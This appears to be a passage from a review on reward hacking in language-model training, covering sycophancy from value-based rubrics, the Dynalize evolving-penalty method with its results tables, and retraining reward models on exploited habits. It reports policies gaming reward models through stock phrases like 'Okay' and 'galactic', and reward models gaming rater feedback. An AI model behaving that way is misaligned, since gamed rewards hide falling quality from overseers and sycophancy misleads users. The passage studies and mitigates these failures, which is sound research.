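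A rubric can also reward the wrong thing because of how its author understands a value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI turn values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria. For each value, they wrote one version of the criteria that emphasized it and one that suppressed it, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against both. After 1,000 training steps, the rubrics that emphasized the values led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often.

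The researchers selected these 20 values from a list of 3,602 because they were likely to have this effect, while values picked at random moved sycophancy in both directions. The result is therefore evidence that some criteria carry this risk, but it doesn't estimate how rubrics usually affect sycophancy. A rubric that rewards empathy could include a separate criterion for correcting false claims, so that an answer can't get full marks by agreeing with them.

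A reward model can also game the feedback used to train it, as when generative reward models repeated criticisms to match more of a rater's arguments. In each case, the list was reasonable for the answers its author had in mind but failed when training produced answers of a different kind.

### Penalties that change during training

One response is to keep watching the policy and add criteria as problems appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate this with a method called Dynalize. It keeps an ordinary reward model and adds a changing list of penalties:

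1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits in answers that scored above average for their prompt.
2. If it finds a habit in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a short description, and a check rules out duplicates. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
3. A smaller AI judge checks every new answer against the list.
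4. The answer's reward is r(answer) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply).
5. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled answer triggers it any more.

Suppose opening a response with "Okay" raises the reward model's score by 0.3. With a penalty of 0.5 for that opening, using it lowers the total reward by 0.2, so training makes it rarer.

The team, mostly from the health company Sword Health, tested the method on counseling and creative writing. The counseling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The table shows scores on outside benchmarks, used as the measure of true quality.

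| Task | Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling | With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. About 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. With penalties, quality still fell slightly from its peak but ended above the best result of ordinary training.

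AI judges scored the counseling benchmark. The main judge was the model that had written the penalties, which could have favored the new method. But the new method's advantage was at least as large when another model, Kimi K3, was the judge, with final scores of 4.06 versus 3.54.

### Retraining the reward model on its own failures

An alternative is to train the reward model against the habits that the policy exploited. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred answer triggered no penalties and the rejected answer triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model on the combined set.

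The policy also hacked the revised reward model, mostly through different habits. The revised model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original, so this usual measure didn't reveal the old weaknesses or the new ones. Letting the policy hold longer conversations, so that repeated phrases appeared in the reward model's input, didn't prevent hacking either.

The experiment suggests that a single better dataset would not solve the problem. The psychologists presumably didn't particularly like "Okay", which is harmless in one reply. It became a fault only when most replies began with it, and a rater who compares two answers at a time can't see that. Feedback that continues during training can catch such a pattern, which supports the conclusion Christiano and colleagues drew from their Pong experiment.

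Penalties that change during training also have limits. They can only target habits that the proposing model detects in the sampled answers, after those habits have begun to spread. A false claim goes unpenalized if neither the proposing model nor the judge detects that it is false. Running the judge also adds computation to every training step.

### Which designs address which errors

The table below relates six choices about feedback to the four sources of error. "Policy" means that researchers trained a policy with the design, "accuracy" means that they tested only the reward model's accuracy, and "argued" means that the entry is based on reasoning or indirect evidence.

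Most of the policy tests compared final scores and didn't track true quality as optimization continued, so they are evidence about whether a design produces better policies, not whether it resists hacking. The exception is the entry for experts and thin labels, which comes from the counseling experiment. The entry for graded labels is based on the nearly identical Arena-Hard scores of policies trained with and without preference strength. The entry for critiques is based on the gains of chatbots trained with RM-NLHF and similar methods. The evidence that experts can supply facts other raters miss comes from physicians' revisions of AI-written rubrics.

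In the policy test for varied raters, keeping every rating worked better than using one person's label, but the test didn't vary the mix of raters. The entry for consistency filters combines the modest gains from repairing labels and from estimating each rater's reliability.

| Design choice | Random mistakes | Shared biases | Facts raters can't see | Labels too thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded labels | Accuracy: helps, with simulated labels | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Policy: no clear gain |
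| Written critiques | Argued: may help by making raters think longer | Argued: lets reviewers spot the bias | Argued: little help | Policy: helps |
| Varied raters | Policy: extra ratings help, variety untested | Argued: helps if groups have different biases | Argued: helps only if some raters know the facts | Argued: no help |
| Experts | Argued: uncertain, since experts also disagree | Argued: removes some lay biases, adds experts' own | Policy: helps | Policy: did not prevent hacking |
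| Consistency filters | Policy: small gains | Argued: no help, and may strengthen the bias | Argued: no help | Argued: no help |
| Delayed feedback | Argued: no help | Argued: helps if the bias causes visible harm | Policy: helps, with simulated outcomes | Argued: little help |
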